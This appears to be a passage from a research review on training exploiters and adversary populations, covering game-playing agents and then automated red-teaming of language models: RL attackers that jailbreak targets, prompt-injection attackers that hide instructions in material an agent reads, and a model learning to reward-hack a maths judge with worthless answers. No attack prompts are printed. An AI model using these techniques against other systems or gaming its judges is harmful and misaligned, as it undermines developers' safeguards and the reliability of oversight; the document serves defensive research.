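The cleaner test is to freeze the finished agent and train a new exploiter against it. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) used this test in *FightLadder* on agents that play Street Fighter II, and Ding's 2026 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, presents the same results. Both players controlled Ryu. The researchers compared five training methods, including an AlphaStar-style league and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which builds a population by repeatedly adding a trained best response to the agents already in it.

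The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters on each side of the screen. At one point in training, the left-hand main agent looked very secure in the league's matrix, beating every agent on the right with high probability except the current main agent. The league produced the highest-rated agent on the left, and PSRO produced the highest-rated agent on the right. The league had used over three times as many training steps as PSRO, so these ratings don't show which method makes better use of compute.

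The researchers then froze the highest-rated agents from each method and trained a new exploiter against them with PPO until it stopped improving. It beat the league agents and the PSRO agents. Such exploiters had win rates of 88 to 97 percent, as reported in the first section, and even 88 percent means that an agent's exploitability is at least 38 points out of a possible 50. Months of training against a varied pool therefore do not replace testing against a new exploiter that has a fixed target and enough time to learn.

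## Populations of adversaries used in training: do they diverge, and does it help?

A StarCraft league gives its exploiters different roles, starting points or target strategies. A simpler design trains several adversaries with the same goal alongside one agent and relies on chance to make them different. If they do diverge, the agent faces a wider range of attacks and should become harder to exploit.

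### Several adversaries with one objective

Vinitsky, Parvate and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained simulated robots this way. They call the method RAP, for robustness via adversary populations. Each adversary adds its own commands to the robot's motor commands, within a quarter of the robot's own range. Every episode uses one adversary, drawn at random, and the other adversaries learn nothing from it. If R(θ, φ) is the robot's average reward when its network has weights θ and the adversary's has weights φ, the objective with n adversaries is

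max over θ of min over φ₁, …, φₙ of (1/n) × Σ R(θ, φᵢ)

Nothing in this formula rewards diversity. The adversaries differ only in their random starting weights and in the episodes they learn from.

Vinitsky and colleagues explain the idea with a robot that walks east in the wind. If a single adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean into that wind and may fall when it stops. A second adversary can then do well by blowing from the south. Since each episode has only one adversary, the robot faces a steady wind from an unknown side and has to learn a more careful walk. A single adversary that picked a random push at every step wouldn't teach the robot this walk, because its pushes would cancel out on average.

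They expected the adversaries to end up identical if the robot had only one failure mode, and to separate if it had several. The formula alone doesn't imply the second part. Against a frozen robot, or any other frozen target, every adversary does best with the most damaging attack, whatever the others are doing, so they should all converge on it however many weaknesses the target has. The adversaries have a reason to separate only because the robot learns. Once it has countered the shared attack, another attack may do just as much damage, and some adversaries can gain by switching.

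Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* that preparing a robot for the worst of several adversaries gives the same solution as preparing it for one, if each adversary is as strong as it can be. The same is true if the robot is trained against the average over the adversaries, as in RAP, because n adversaries that all do the greatest possible damage do the same damage on average as one. Any benefit from using several adversaries must therefore come from how training works in practice, where a single adversary can get stuck on a weak attack.

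Dong and colleagues' method trains the robot on the average of the k most damaging adversaries and leaves the others unchanged until they rank among those k again. They report that it produced more robust robots than RAP, which trains the robot as much against weak adversaries as against strong ones.

### Did the adversaries separate?

Vinitsky and colleagues tested each robot against adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained with three adversaries did well in this test. Robots trained with one did very badly, though they did well against their own adversary.

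The first result suggests that separate runs produced attacks that need different defences, although each adversary had trained against a different robot. The second is harder to interpret because each score was an average over three adversaries, which could partly hide the effect of a single damaging one, and because adversaries that share the training time may be weaker.

Vinitsky and colleagues never compared the adversaries within a population, so they didn't show that the adversaries learned different behavior. There is some reason to doubt that they did, since Hedayatian and colleagues found that 32 walking policies trained with different seeds learned nearly the same gait. Researchers could check directly by freezing the robot's policy, putting every adversary in the same situations and comparing the forces they apply.

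The stronger evidence that RAP helps comes from tests with changed friction. The table gives the average reward over eight such tests, none of which the robots had trained on. Domain randomisation, in the last column, trains the robot on a range of masses and friction levels chosen by the researchers.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
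| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Going from one adversary to three raised Hopper's reward by 75 percent. The best population improved on one adversary by 13 percent for HalfCheetah and 2 percent for Ant. Hopper's gain came from five of the eight tests, where the average rose from about 1,200 to 2,200. In the other three, Hopper scored between 490 and 610 with any number of adversaries, about the same as with none, while training with domain randomisation scored about 1,700. Adding more adversaries of the same kind didn't help in these three tests, perhaps because no adversary could imitate the test conditions by altering motor commands.

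Vinitsky and colleagues also tried up to eleven adversaries on Hopper. Results improved up to three adversaries and then roughly declined. They kept the total amount of training fixed, so each adversary in a larger population learned from fewer episodes. They suspect this caused the decline but didn't test it, and they say they have no compelling theory of why several adversaries help.

### Testing with new exploiters

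Changed friction and borrowed adversaries are milder tests than an exploiter trained against the finished agent. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) used new exploiters in two small zero-sum games. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. In Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work out which one it is by watching the defender.

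They trained one agent against n opponents that differed only in their random seed. Unlike RAP's adversaries, each opponent trained for as many steps as the agent did, so a larger population didn't make the opponents weaker, but total training rose to n + 1 times the agent's own. They then froze five agents from each setting and trained three exploiters against each.

One Laser Tag experiment compared agents trained by self-play with agents trained against populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents, all for 25 million steps. Exploiters needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating the self-play agents, and almost twice as many to start beating agents trained against 80 opponents. Exploiters generally needed more steps as the population grew, though the results were noisy and each increase in size brought a smaller relative gain.

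Training 80 opponents for 25 million steps each takes 2 billion steps, yet this defence made the exploiter train for fewer than 15 million extra steps. Czempin and Gleave note that a defender can sometimes limit how often an attacker may play against the agent, and then even a modest delay would be useful. They also argue that more self-play usually brings little once an agent has stopped improving, so a defender with spare computing power may have no better use for it.

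The population-trained agents were still exploitable, since exploiters that kept training eventually beat them on average. Against the self-play agents, the exploiters' average score fell after about 20 million steps, which suggests that the exploiters' training was unstable. The fall made self-play look like the better defence by the end, but the exploiters' earlier, stronger versions still count towards the lower bound on exploitability. Some self-play agents were also hard to exploit from the beginning, and population training produced less variation between agents.

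The number of opponents had a different effect in Simple Push. Exploiters initially failed to beat the self-play agents, so Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which the players could send each other one of 50 meaningless signals. A perfect player would ignore them. With the channel, exploiters playing as the defender scored almost twice as much as an ordinary opponent did against self-play aggressors. Training the aggressor against just two opponents removed nearly all of this advantage, and using 4, 8 or 16 made no clear further difference.

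Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, or that it takes very little variety to learn to ignore the signals. Either explanation would fit the idea that a population stops helping once it has covered the available weaknesses. But they didn't classify the opponents' strategies, so they can't say how many distinct strategies the 80 opponents in Laser Tag used. They ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if training made them as different as possible.

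### A pool that defends

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) gives each new policy a reason to differ from the old ones by changing the opponent it has to beat. Each player starts with a small pool of policies, and the method repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy in one player's pool against every policy in the other's, and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to decide how often each player should use each policy. The usual choice is a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, in which players can only choose from their pools.
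3. Freeze the opponent's mixture and train a best response to it.
4. Add the response to the pool.

The third step is the same as training an exploiter against a mixture of policies, but the pool is used to play against outside opponents rather than to attack one agent. It chooses a policy at random before each game, and the opponents try to exploit it. Mixing is essential here because the opponent is a best response to the mixture, though it gives no advantage against a frozen target.

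Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, score such a pool by its population exploitability:

PE(pool) = min over mixtures σ of the pool of exploitability(σ)

This measure is how much the best opponent would win against the safest mixture of the pool's policies, averaged over the two roles if the game is asymmetric. Lower is better, and adding a policy cannot raise it, because the mixture can give the new policy zero probability.

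Rock-paper-scissors shows how this differs from the exploitability of the mixture that PSRO currently uses. Suppose both players start with only rock, and a win scores 1 point:

| Pool | PSRO's mixture | Exploitability of that mixture | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | 0 | 0 |

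With only rock and paper, the equilibrium choice is paper, since it never loses to either. An outside opponent can beat it every time with scissors. The safest mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper, which loses an average of 1/3 per game against either scissors or paper. Adding paper therefore improved the pool, although PSRO's own mixture was as exploitable as before.

In larger games, researchers have to estimate population exploitability. The estimate can be too low if the exploiter is poorly trained, or too high if researchers fail to find the safest mixture.

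### The case for rewarding difference

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed a similar measure with the sign reversed, called population effectivity, which is the score that a pool's best mixture guarantees against any opponent. In the paper's example, one player's pool contains rock, paper and scissors, and the other's contains only rock. At the equilibrium between these pools, the first player always plays paper, so both players have an ordinary exploitability of 1. The first player's effectivity is 0, the best possible score, because its pool contains everything needed for perfect play.

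One extension of policy-space response oracles (PSRO) adds two diversity rewards. Behavioural diversity rewards a new policy for reaching situations and taking actions that are rare under the current mixture of policies. Response diversity rewards it for a pattern of wins and losses that no mixture of existing policies could produce.

In a test game with cyclic strategies, using both rewards raised effectivity from −0.125 to −0.122 against the strongest opponents tried, while exploitability stayed at about 0.13. Liu and colleagues take this as a benefit that exploitability doesn't capture, although it is very small. The two measures differed more clearly when only the behavioural reward was used, with effectivity almost unchanged at −0.126 and exploitability rising to 0.41. The pool was about as good as before, but the mixture PSRO produced from it was much worse.

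Yao and colleagues object to rewarding unusual results. They prove that widening the range of results a pool can achieve against the current opponents is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering its population exploitability. A policy can earn such a reward by deliberately losing. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option, resigning, which loses to everything else. Adding it to a pool of rock and paper produces a new pattern of results but leaves the population exploitability at 1/3, because the pool's best mixture never includes resigning.

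Their alternative, PSD-PSRO, compares what policies do. A new policy is trained to maximise

u(π, σ) + λ × min over π′ in the policy hull of D(π, π′)

where u(π, σ) is its winnings against the opponent's mixture, the policy hull is the set of all mixtures of the existing policies, and D is the average difference (KL divergence) between two policies' action probabilities. The weight λ sets how much difference is worth. Yao and colleagues prove that enlarging the hull never makes a pool more exploitable, and that if it can't be enlarged any further, the pool contains an equilibrium.

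The first guarantee is weak because adding any policy satisfies it, and even a policy of resigning enlarges the policy hull. The proof therefore doesn't show that the reward makes PSRO faster, which only experiments can establish. In Yao and colleagues' tests, PSD-PSRO had lower population exploitability than the other PSRO methods in Leduc poker and on a table of results between 888 StarCraft II agents. In Goofspiel it won 58 percent of games against plain PSRO, but a win rate between two populations is weak evidence of how exploitable either is.

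### Choosing additions by what they do for the pool

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods, giving each the same number of game steps. The table shows the paper's estimates of population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, with and without PSD-PSRO's diversity reward. Its rows are four ways of weighting the pool before training a response. Uniform gives every policy equal weight, while replicator dynamics and AlphaRank favour successful policies by imitating evolution.

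| Weighting | 19.2m steps: plain | With diversity | 76.8m steps: plain | With diversity | 153.6m steps: plain | With diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.284 | 0.335 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.498 | 0.562 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.188 | 0.251 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

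The diversity reward made the pools worse at first with all four weightings, and at half the budget they were still no better than pools without it. By the end, it had clearly helped with two of the weightings, replicator dynamics and uniform. The final differences for the other two were within the variation between runs. A policy that gives up some winnings to be different seems to be a poor early addition to a pool, though it may help later.

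Zhang and colleagues' own method, Global PSRO, reached 0.046 with the same budget, about a third of the next best method's result. Each round, it trains candidate responses to several mixtures of the pool. It then estimates the population exploitability with each candidate added and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. It also keeps the exploiter trained to make that estimate, so each round adds two policies. Siboni and colleagues chose their steel-mill controllers in much the same way.

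They have a theoretical reason for using information from outside the pool. For any weighting rule that uses only the results between existing policies, they construct games in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every possible strategy first. Ordinary games do not necessarily cause this problem. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game with three cards, plain PSRO with Nash weighting slightly outperformed Global PSRO.

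Zhang and colleagues generated varied candidates and used a separate test of usefulness to decide which ones to keep. Both the variety and the test mattered, since results were much worse with only one candidate mixture, or when candidates were picked at random from the same varied set. Also giving the candidates a diversity reward improved results most in Leduc poker, with smaller or inconsistent gains in the other games.

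### Sabotage in cooperative games

Diversity rewards can fail more badly when the players share a goal. Researchers who want different styles of teamwork often use adversarial diversity, which rewards agents for scoring well with their own partners and badly with partners from other pairs. The agents can satisfy the second condition by ruining the game whenever they play with an agent from another pair. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage, because the agents also lower their own reward.

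They illustrate it with a game in which both players receive the number shown:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D | Player 2: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two sensible pairs are A with C and B with E. Each scores 1 with its own partner and 0 after a swap. If the diversity score subtracts a quarter of the swapped results, the weight Lauffer and colleagues use in their experiments, it is 1 + 1 − 0.25 × (0 + 0) = 2. Changing C to D lowers the first pair's result by 0.1, but B with D scores −1, so the diversity score rises to 0.9 + 1 − 0.25 × (0 − 1) = 2.15. Training on this score therefore rewards D over C, although C is better whatever player 1 does.

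Lauffer and colleagues rule this out by requiring every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. C and E meet that condition, but D doesn't. In a zero-sum game, the condition doesn't limit an exploiter, because whatever hurts the target helps the exploiter.

Their method, Rational Policy Gradient, enforces the condition by giving each agent an extra training partner, called a manipulator. The agent learns mainly to maximise its reward when playing with its manipulator. The manipulator calculates how its behaviour will affect the agent's next learning steps and adjusts its play so that what the agent learns serves the diversity goal. The researchers discard the manipulators after training. They have no proof that the agents always end up rational, and adding the manipulators made training take about three times as long as ordinary adversarial diversity.

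In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together, pairs trained with ordinary adversarial diversity in a small kitchen scored 240 together and 1.25 after swapping partners. The agents caused this drop by standing in front of the plates to block their new partners, so it was not good evidence that the pairs had learned incompatible styles. Pairs trained with Rational Policy Gradient scored 240 both before and after the swap, so there seems to be little real variety to find in this kitchen.

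Lauffer and colleagues also used the method to attack frozen agents in a game where players earn points by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. The first attack looked for a rational partner with whom the agent would score badly. The second also required that a different agent could do well with that partner. An agent trained by self-play scored 0.98 normally, 0.96 under the first attack and 0.16 under the second. The first attack could have found the same damaging partner, but its training missed it.

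Diversity training did not remove this weakness. Agents trained with the diversity version of Rational Policy Gradient scored 0.25 under the second attack, while agents trained against a partner chosen by that attack's rule scored 0.84.

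## Language-model red-teaming: trained attackers that narrow

In automated red-teaming, one language model (the attacker) writes prompts meant to make another (the target) misbehave, and a judge, usually a third model, decides which prompts worked. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the successful ones.

The attacker is an exploiter, so its true success rate is a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve. The measured rate can be too high to serve as that bound, because a harmless reply that the judge marks as harmful counts as a success. Developers also retrain the target on the prompts that worked, and training on many versions of one attack may do little to protect it against others.

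### Success rises while variety falls

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained three attackers, each with its own random seed and its own set of 96 harmful requests. For each request, the attacker wrote 16 prompts, earning 1 point for each prompt that made the target comply and nothing for the rest. After every second attacker update, Tava retrained the target to refuse some of the prompts that had worked.

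Tava tested the attackers against the original target on 26 other requests. Before training, an attacker's first prompt for a request succeeded 0 to 4 percent of the time. After 24 updates, it succeeded 73, 58 and 81 percent of the time in the three runs.

To measure variety, Tava used attack diversity retention. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. If d_b is the average distance between the prompts written for request b, then

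retention = Σ d_b (trained attacker) / Σ d_b (untrained attacker)

A value of 1 means the prompts are as spread out as they were before training. In the first run, the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143, a retention of about 0.64, and the other two runs ended at 0.60 and 0.62. In two of the three runs, retention rose to 1.41 and 1.66 before it fell.

Some of the loss of variety may not matter. Longer prompts tend to lie closer together, and the prompts grew longer in every run. When Tava compared only prompts of similar length, retention was about 0.7. The untrained attackers' variety also came mostly from prompts that failed, so dropping those prompts loses no weaknesses.

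All three runs lost about the same amount of variety but ended with different mixtures of strategies. Fictional or hypothetical framing was the most common strategy in every run, but it accounted for 79 percent of successful prompts in one, 63 percent in another and 32 percent in the third. The third run also relied heavily on invented backstories, changes of format and attempts to override the target's rules. Pooling the runs would give developers a broader set of attacks than the first run alone.

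Each of the three attackers succeeded at least once on all 26 requests when given eight tries per request, so more attackers couldn't have improved the bound for an opponent who can retry.

### Fixed and moving targets

A second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared an attacker whose target kept learning with one whose target stayed frozen. Only the frozen case resembles measuring exploitability, because an attacker whose target keeps learning spends much of its training on versions of it that no longer exist.

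After 12 updates, retention was 0.50 with the frozen target and 0.89 with the moving one. After 24 updates, it was 0.52 and 0.55, respectively. Updating the target delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. Halving the attacker's learning rate delayed it further, and retention in that run ended at 0.71.

The gap at 12 updates probably exaggerates the effect. Tava ran each condition once, and the two runs already differed by 0.16 after two updates, when their set-ups were still identical. But the frozen run's retention at 12 updates was still well below those of the attackers with moving targets in the first study, which were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at that point.

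Another of Tava's results matters more for the bound. Tava tried both attackers on the original target after 24 updates. The attacker that had trained against that target throughout succeeded with 67 percent of its prompts, and the one that had trained against a changing target succeeded with 84 percent. With one run of each, the difference could be luck. Alternatively, the first attacker may have settled too early on a mediocre approach, as several Go exploiters seem to have done, while the changing target kept the second one searching.

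### Why the prompts converge

Tava traces the narrowing to a reward that pays only for success. The training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each prompt with the others written for the same request:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 12 of the 16 prompts use a common style, of which 8 succeed, and the other 4 use a rarer style, of which 2 succeed. The average reward is 10/16 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each success has an advantage of 0.77 and each failure −1.29. The average advantage is 0.09 for the common style and −0.26 for the rarer one. Training therefore discourages the rarer style, which works half the time, because the common style works two thirds of the time.

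Something close to this happened in both runs. Tava grouped prompts by their first four words. By the end, more than 80 percent of the prompts used the most common opening, and these succeeded about 60 percent of the time. Prompts with other openings still succeeded about half the time, but the attackers had almost stopped writing them. Dropping them makes sense if the only goal is a higher success rate, but a developer would want to see the weaknesses they exploit.

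Other measurements fit the same explanation. Successful prompts were less varied than the full set of prompts at all 72 updates in the first study's runs. New prompts that closely resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other new prompts, whether or not the target had just changed. Tava also found that neither a few very large updates nor the random choice of training prompts explained much of the narrowing.

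Tava never changed the reward, so the explanation is untested. It is also unclear why some prompts have an advantage. The target may be weaker against them, or the judge may be more likely to count them as successes.

### The exploit tried most often

Success rates alone don't determine which attacks an attacker settles on, because it can learn only from the attacks it tries. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in a different setting, training a small language model on mathematics problems while another model judged its answers. The judges wrongly accepted some worthless answers, such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare claim to be correct, so the model in training was the exploiter and the judge was its target.

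Before training, Lyu and colleagues calculated the exposure of each of 14 such loopholes:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers that use the loophole × chance that the judge accepts it

The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first loophole it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2.

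Suppose the model writes 256 answers per step. It uses loophole A in 2 percent of them, and the judge accepts A 60 percent of the time. It uses loophole B in 0.5 percent, and the judge accepts B 90 percent of the time. A earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 rewards per step, and B earns 256 × 0.005 × 0.9 = 1.2. In the main runs, a loophole took hold after earning between 234 and 804 rewards. If each loophole needs 400 rewards and the rates stay constant, A takes hold after about 130 steps and B after about 347, so B would not take hold in a 300-step run. In practice, each reward makes the model use that loophole more often, which speeds up both and helps A crowd out B.

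These numbers are close to those in four of the researchers' smaller tests, where the winning loophole was 3.6 to 5.6 times as frequent as its rival but had a lower acceptance rate. In three of them, the rival later took over. In the fourth, the model had already stopped using the rival and stayed with the weaker exploit, so its score understated how exploitable the judge was.

The result implies that exploiters differing only by seed should usually find the same exploit first. They have the same exposures because they start with the same model's behavior and face the same success rates against one frozen target. Seeds should matter more when two exposures are nearly equal, or when every exploit is so rare that the first few successes depend on chance. This is an inference, because each new seed in Lyu and colleagues' experiments came with a new starting model.

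They did show that changing the starting model can change which exploit an attacker learns. Against one judge, training from one starting model settled on the loophole with the highest acceptance rate, but training from two others settled on other loopholes. The TStarBot-X league used the same effect by starting its StarCraft exploiters from models of different human tactics.

Blocking a loophole also redirects the search. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one loophole blocked and, in three of them, correctly predicted which loophole would win instead. Blocking the loophole that had originally won delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

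Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model to give it a starting tendency to use the loopholes. Without this fine-tuning, it used any of the 14 loopholes in only 19 of 174,760 answers and learned none of them in 300 training steps. Real exploits may be even rarer, in which case extra short runs would help little.

### Retraining the target and resetting the attacker

One way to move an attacker past its most frequent exploit is to stop that exploit from earning reward. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) does this through sequential patching, periodically retraining the target to refuse the prompts found so far and then resetting the attacker to its starting model. After several rounds, it pools the prompts and trains a final attacker to imitate them.

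They compared this with a single long run of GFlowNet training, a method that already aims for variety. Instead of seeking the single best prompt, it tries to write each prompt with a probability proportional to

starting model's probability × exp(reward / β)

where β controls how strongly reward counts. If two prompts pay equally and the starting model writes one of them ten times as often, so does the ideal trained attacker. Even with perfect training, the starting model's habits would therefore persist.

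Both attackers made the same number of queries to the target, so this is one of the few comparisons of a series of exploiters with one long run on an equal budget. Yun and colleagues then retrained one copy of the target on each attacker's prompts. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28 percent of the time against the copy trained on the GFlowNet prompts, while the GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07 percent of the time against the copy trained on prompts from Active Attacks. By the logic of the patch test, the series found nearly all the weaknesses that the single run found, as well as others that it missed. Variety levelled off after five rounds, and retraining the target added about 6 percent to the training time.

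Tava's target also kept learning, but the attacks still narrowed. The difference is probably that Tava's updates were small, at about 12 optimisation steps each, and the attacker was never reset. Late in training, 57 to 65 percent of the attacker's prompts still worked against the current target, about as many as against the frozen one, so training did not push the attacker towards new attacks.

Active Attacks doesn't show whether the retraining or the reset had the larger effect. Prompts from later rounds were found against a patched target, so they count towards the bound for the original target only after they are tested on it.

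### Rewarding new strategies

A simpler remedy is to reward the attacker for writing different prompts, but the result depends on how difference is measured. Yun and colleagues found that some attackers' prompts were far apart by embedding distance but concentrated on a few kinds of harm.

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in two existing prompt-injection attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. PISmith encourages unpredictable word choices, and RL-Hammer has been tried with rewards for prompts that share few words or have distant embeddings. An attacker can satisfy these incentives by rewording a prompt or adding irrelevant text while still using the same strategy.

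He and colleagues saw the consequences when they retrained targets on the attacks. Against one target, PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33 percent. But after retraining with reinforcement learning, the strongest of three new attacks succeeded on 47.5 percent of tasks against the target trained on PISmith's attacks, and on 27.5 percent against the target trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's larger collection gave the worse result in three of four such comparisons. There were only 40 test tasks, so each task accounts for 2.5 points and the 20-point difference here is eight tasks.

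PIPETTE tries to reward new strategies directly. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm then reduces these descriptions to a dictionary of recurring strategies, and another model grades how fully the dictionary explains each new attack, from 0 to 1. The bonus is

success × (1 − explained)

where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack that the dictionary explains at 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.1, one explained at 0.2 earns 0.8, and a failed attack earns nothing however original it is. PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary regularly and keeps the old strategies in it, so the attacker can't profit by returning to them.

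The target stays frozen while the attacker trains, so any gain comes from the attacker's reward and not from patching the target. PIPETTE's dictionary eventually scored about 0.60 at explaining an unseen set of attacks for one target and 0.77 for another, while RL-Hammer's levelled off near 0.20 and 0.35. PIPETTE also succeeded on more training tasks (71 and 41 percent) than either rival, so its attacks were more varied without being less successful. Targets retrained on PIPETTE's attacks were the most robust in all four comparisons.

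The coverage scores warrant some caution because the reward and the test use the same kind of language-model grading. The results from the retrained targets are stronger evidence, although the attackers also differed in how many attacks they supplied.

### Four attackers and four defenders

PIPETTE makes one attacker vary its strategies over time. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) instead trained four attackers alongside four defenders. Each attacker hides a known type of security flaw in a change to a real program, and the defenders review the change. The attacker is rewarded only if the program still works and an automated exploit succeeds, so no judge has to guess whether the flaw is real.

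Every 50 rounds, the method removes the weakest member on a side and replaces it with a mutated copy of another member or a blend of two. A member's fitness combines its results with how much it differs from its most similar peer. Diversity therefore affects which members survive without changing what each is rewarded for.

When Pahwa and colleagues removed both the replacement step and the diversity term, strategy coverage fell from 5.4 to 3.2 on a six-point scale of concealment techniques, but accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points. One would expect such a small drop in accuracy if most flaws resemble the most common ones. Because the study removed both parts together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the diversity term.

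The table shows how the defenders performed after training. Accuracy refers to reviews of unseen programs, where guessing would score 50 percent. The last column comes from a separate experiment on harmful prompts, where lower is better.

| Training | Accuracy on code | Harmful prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker and one defender | 61.4% | 8.2% |
| Four of each, ordinary credit | 62.5% | 5.9% |
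| Four of each, credit relative to peers | 64.8% | 4.6% |

Ordinary credit assignment compares each result with the average over a whole batch, which mixes easy and hard tasks. The full method compares it with a peer's result on the same task against the same opponents. On code, using a population added 1.1 points at an equal training budget, and changing the credit assignment added another 2.3. As in the StarCraft leagues, improving the learning method mattered at least as much as adding members. All these figures measure defenders, and the study doesn't report whether four attackers would find more weaknesses in a single frozen defender than one attacker would.

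### Zero to sixteen findings

Some red-teaming tools search without training an attacker, and their results can also vary greatly by seed. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) adapted Go-Explore, which stores the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further, as in quality-diversity search. They tested it on an agent that ran GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, and had access to files, email and the web.

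Across five seeds, a simple rule for deciding when situations count as the same produced 2, 0, 1, 3 and 3 findings, and a detailed rule produced 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2. The detailed rule's average is higher, 4.6 against 1.8, only because of the first seed, which would have shown an eightfold improvement if it had been the only one run. Over the other four seeds, each rule produced seven findings in total.

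The findings here are unconfirmed. Bhatt and colleagues estimate that 70 to 90 percent of them were false, so keeping the run with the most findings could select the one with the most false positives.

They also ran up to 100 searches with different seeds, counting only attacks they could verify. The first 20 searches found four types of attack. The next 80 raised the number of attacks from 10 to 54 but added no new types. With a filter that blocked suspicious text, every attack was of the same type, however many searches they ran.

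### What should carry over to games

A success-only reward should have the same effect in games, because the effect does not depend on language. PIPETTE's rule of counting novelty only when the attack succeeds should also be useful there, and the ice-hockey method RAID already does something similar.

Exposure is probably also useful for exploiters that start from a trained player, but it is less useful for those that start from random weights. An exploiter with random weights would almost never complete a long attack by chance, so every complex exploit begins with an exposure near zero. The exploits it finds then depend on which first steps earn reward during training, and exposure measured beforehand can't predict that.

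The specific retention figures apply only to text. They depend on an embedding model and on the length of the prompts, and a value of 0.6 has no equivalent in Go or poker. Rewording roughly corresponds to robots moving in new ways that don't affect their opponent. But games don't have the problem of the unreliable judge, because the rules determine who won.

Resetting the attacker is also much easier with language models. A fresh copy can already phrase a request in many ways, so it can begin a new search at once. KataGo's original cyclic exploiter needed more than 2,000 GPU-days of training from random weights, so resetting a Go exploiter completely after every patch would take far more compute. AlphaStar's exploiters avoided most of that training by resetting to an imitation model, but this is possible only where such a model exists, and its tendencies will influence which exploits the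 attacker finds first.
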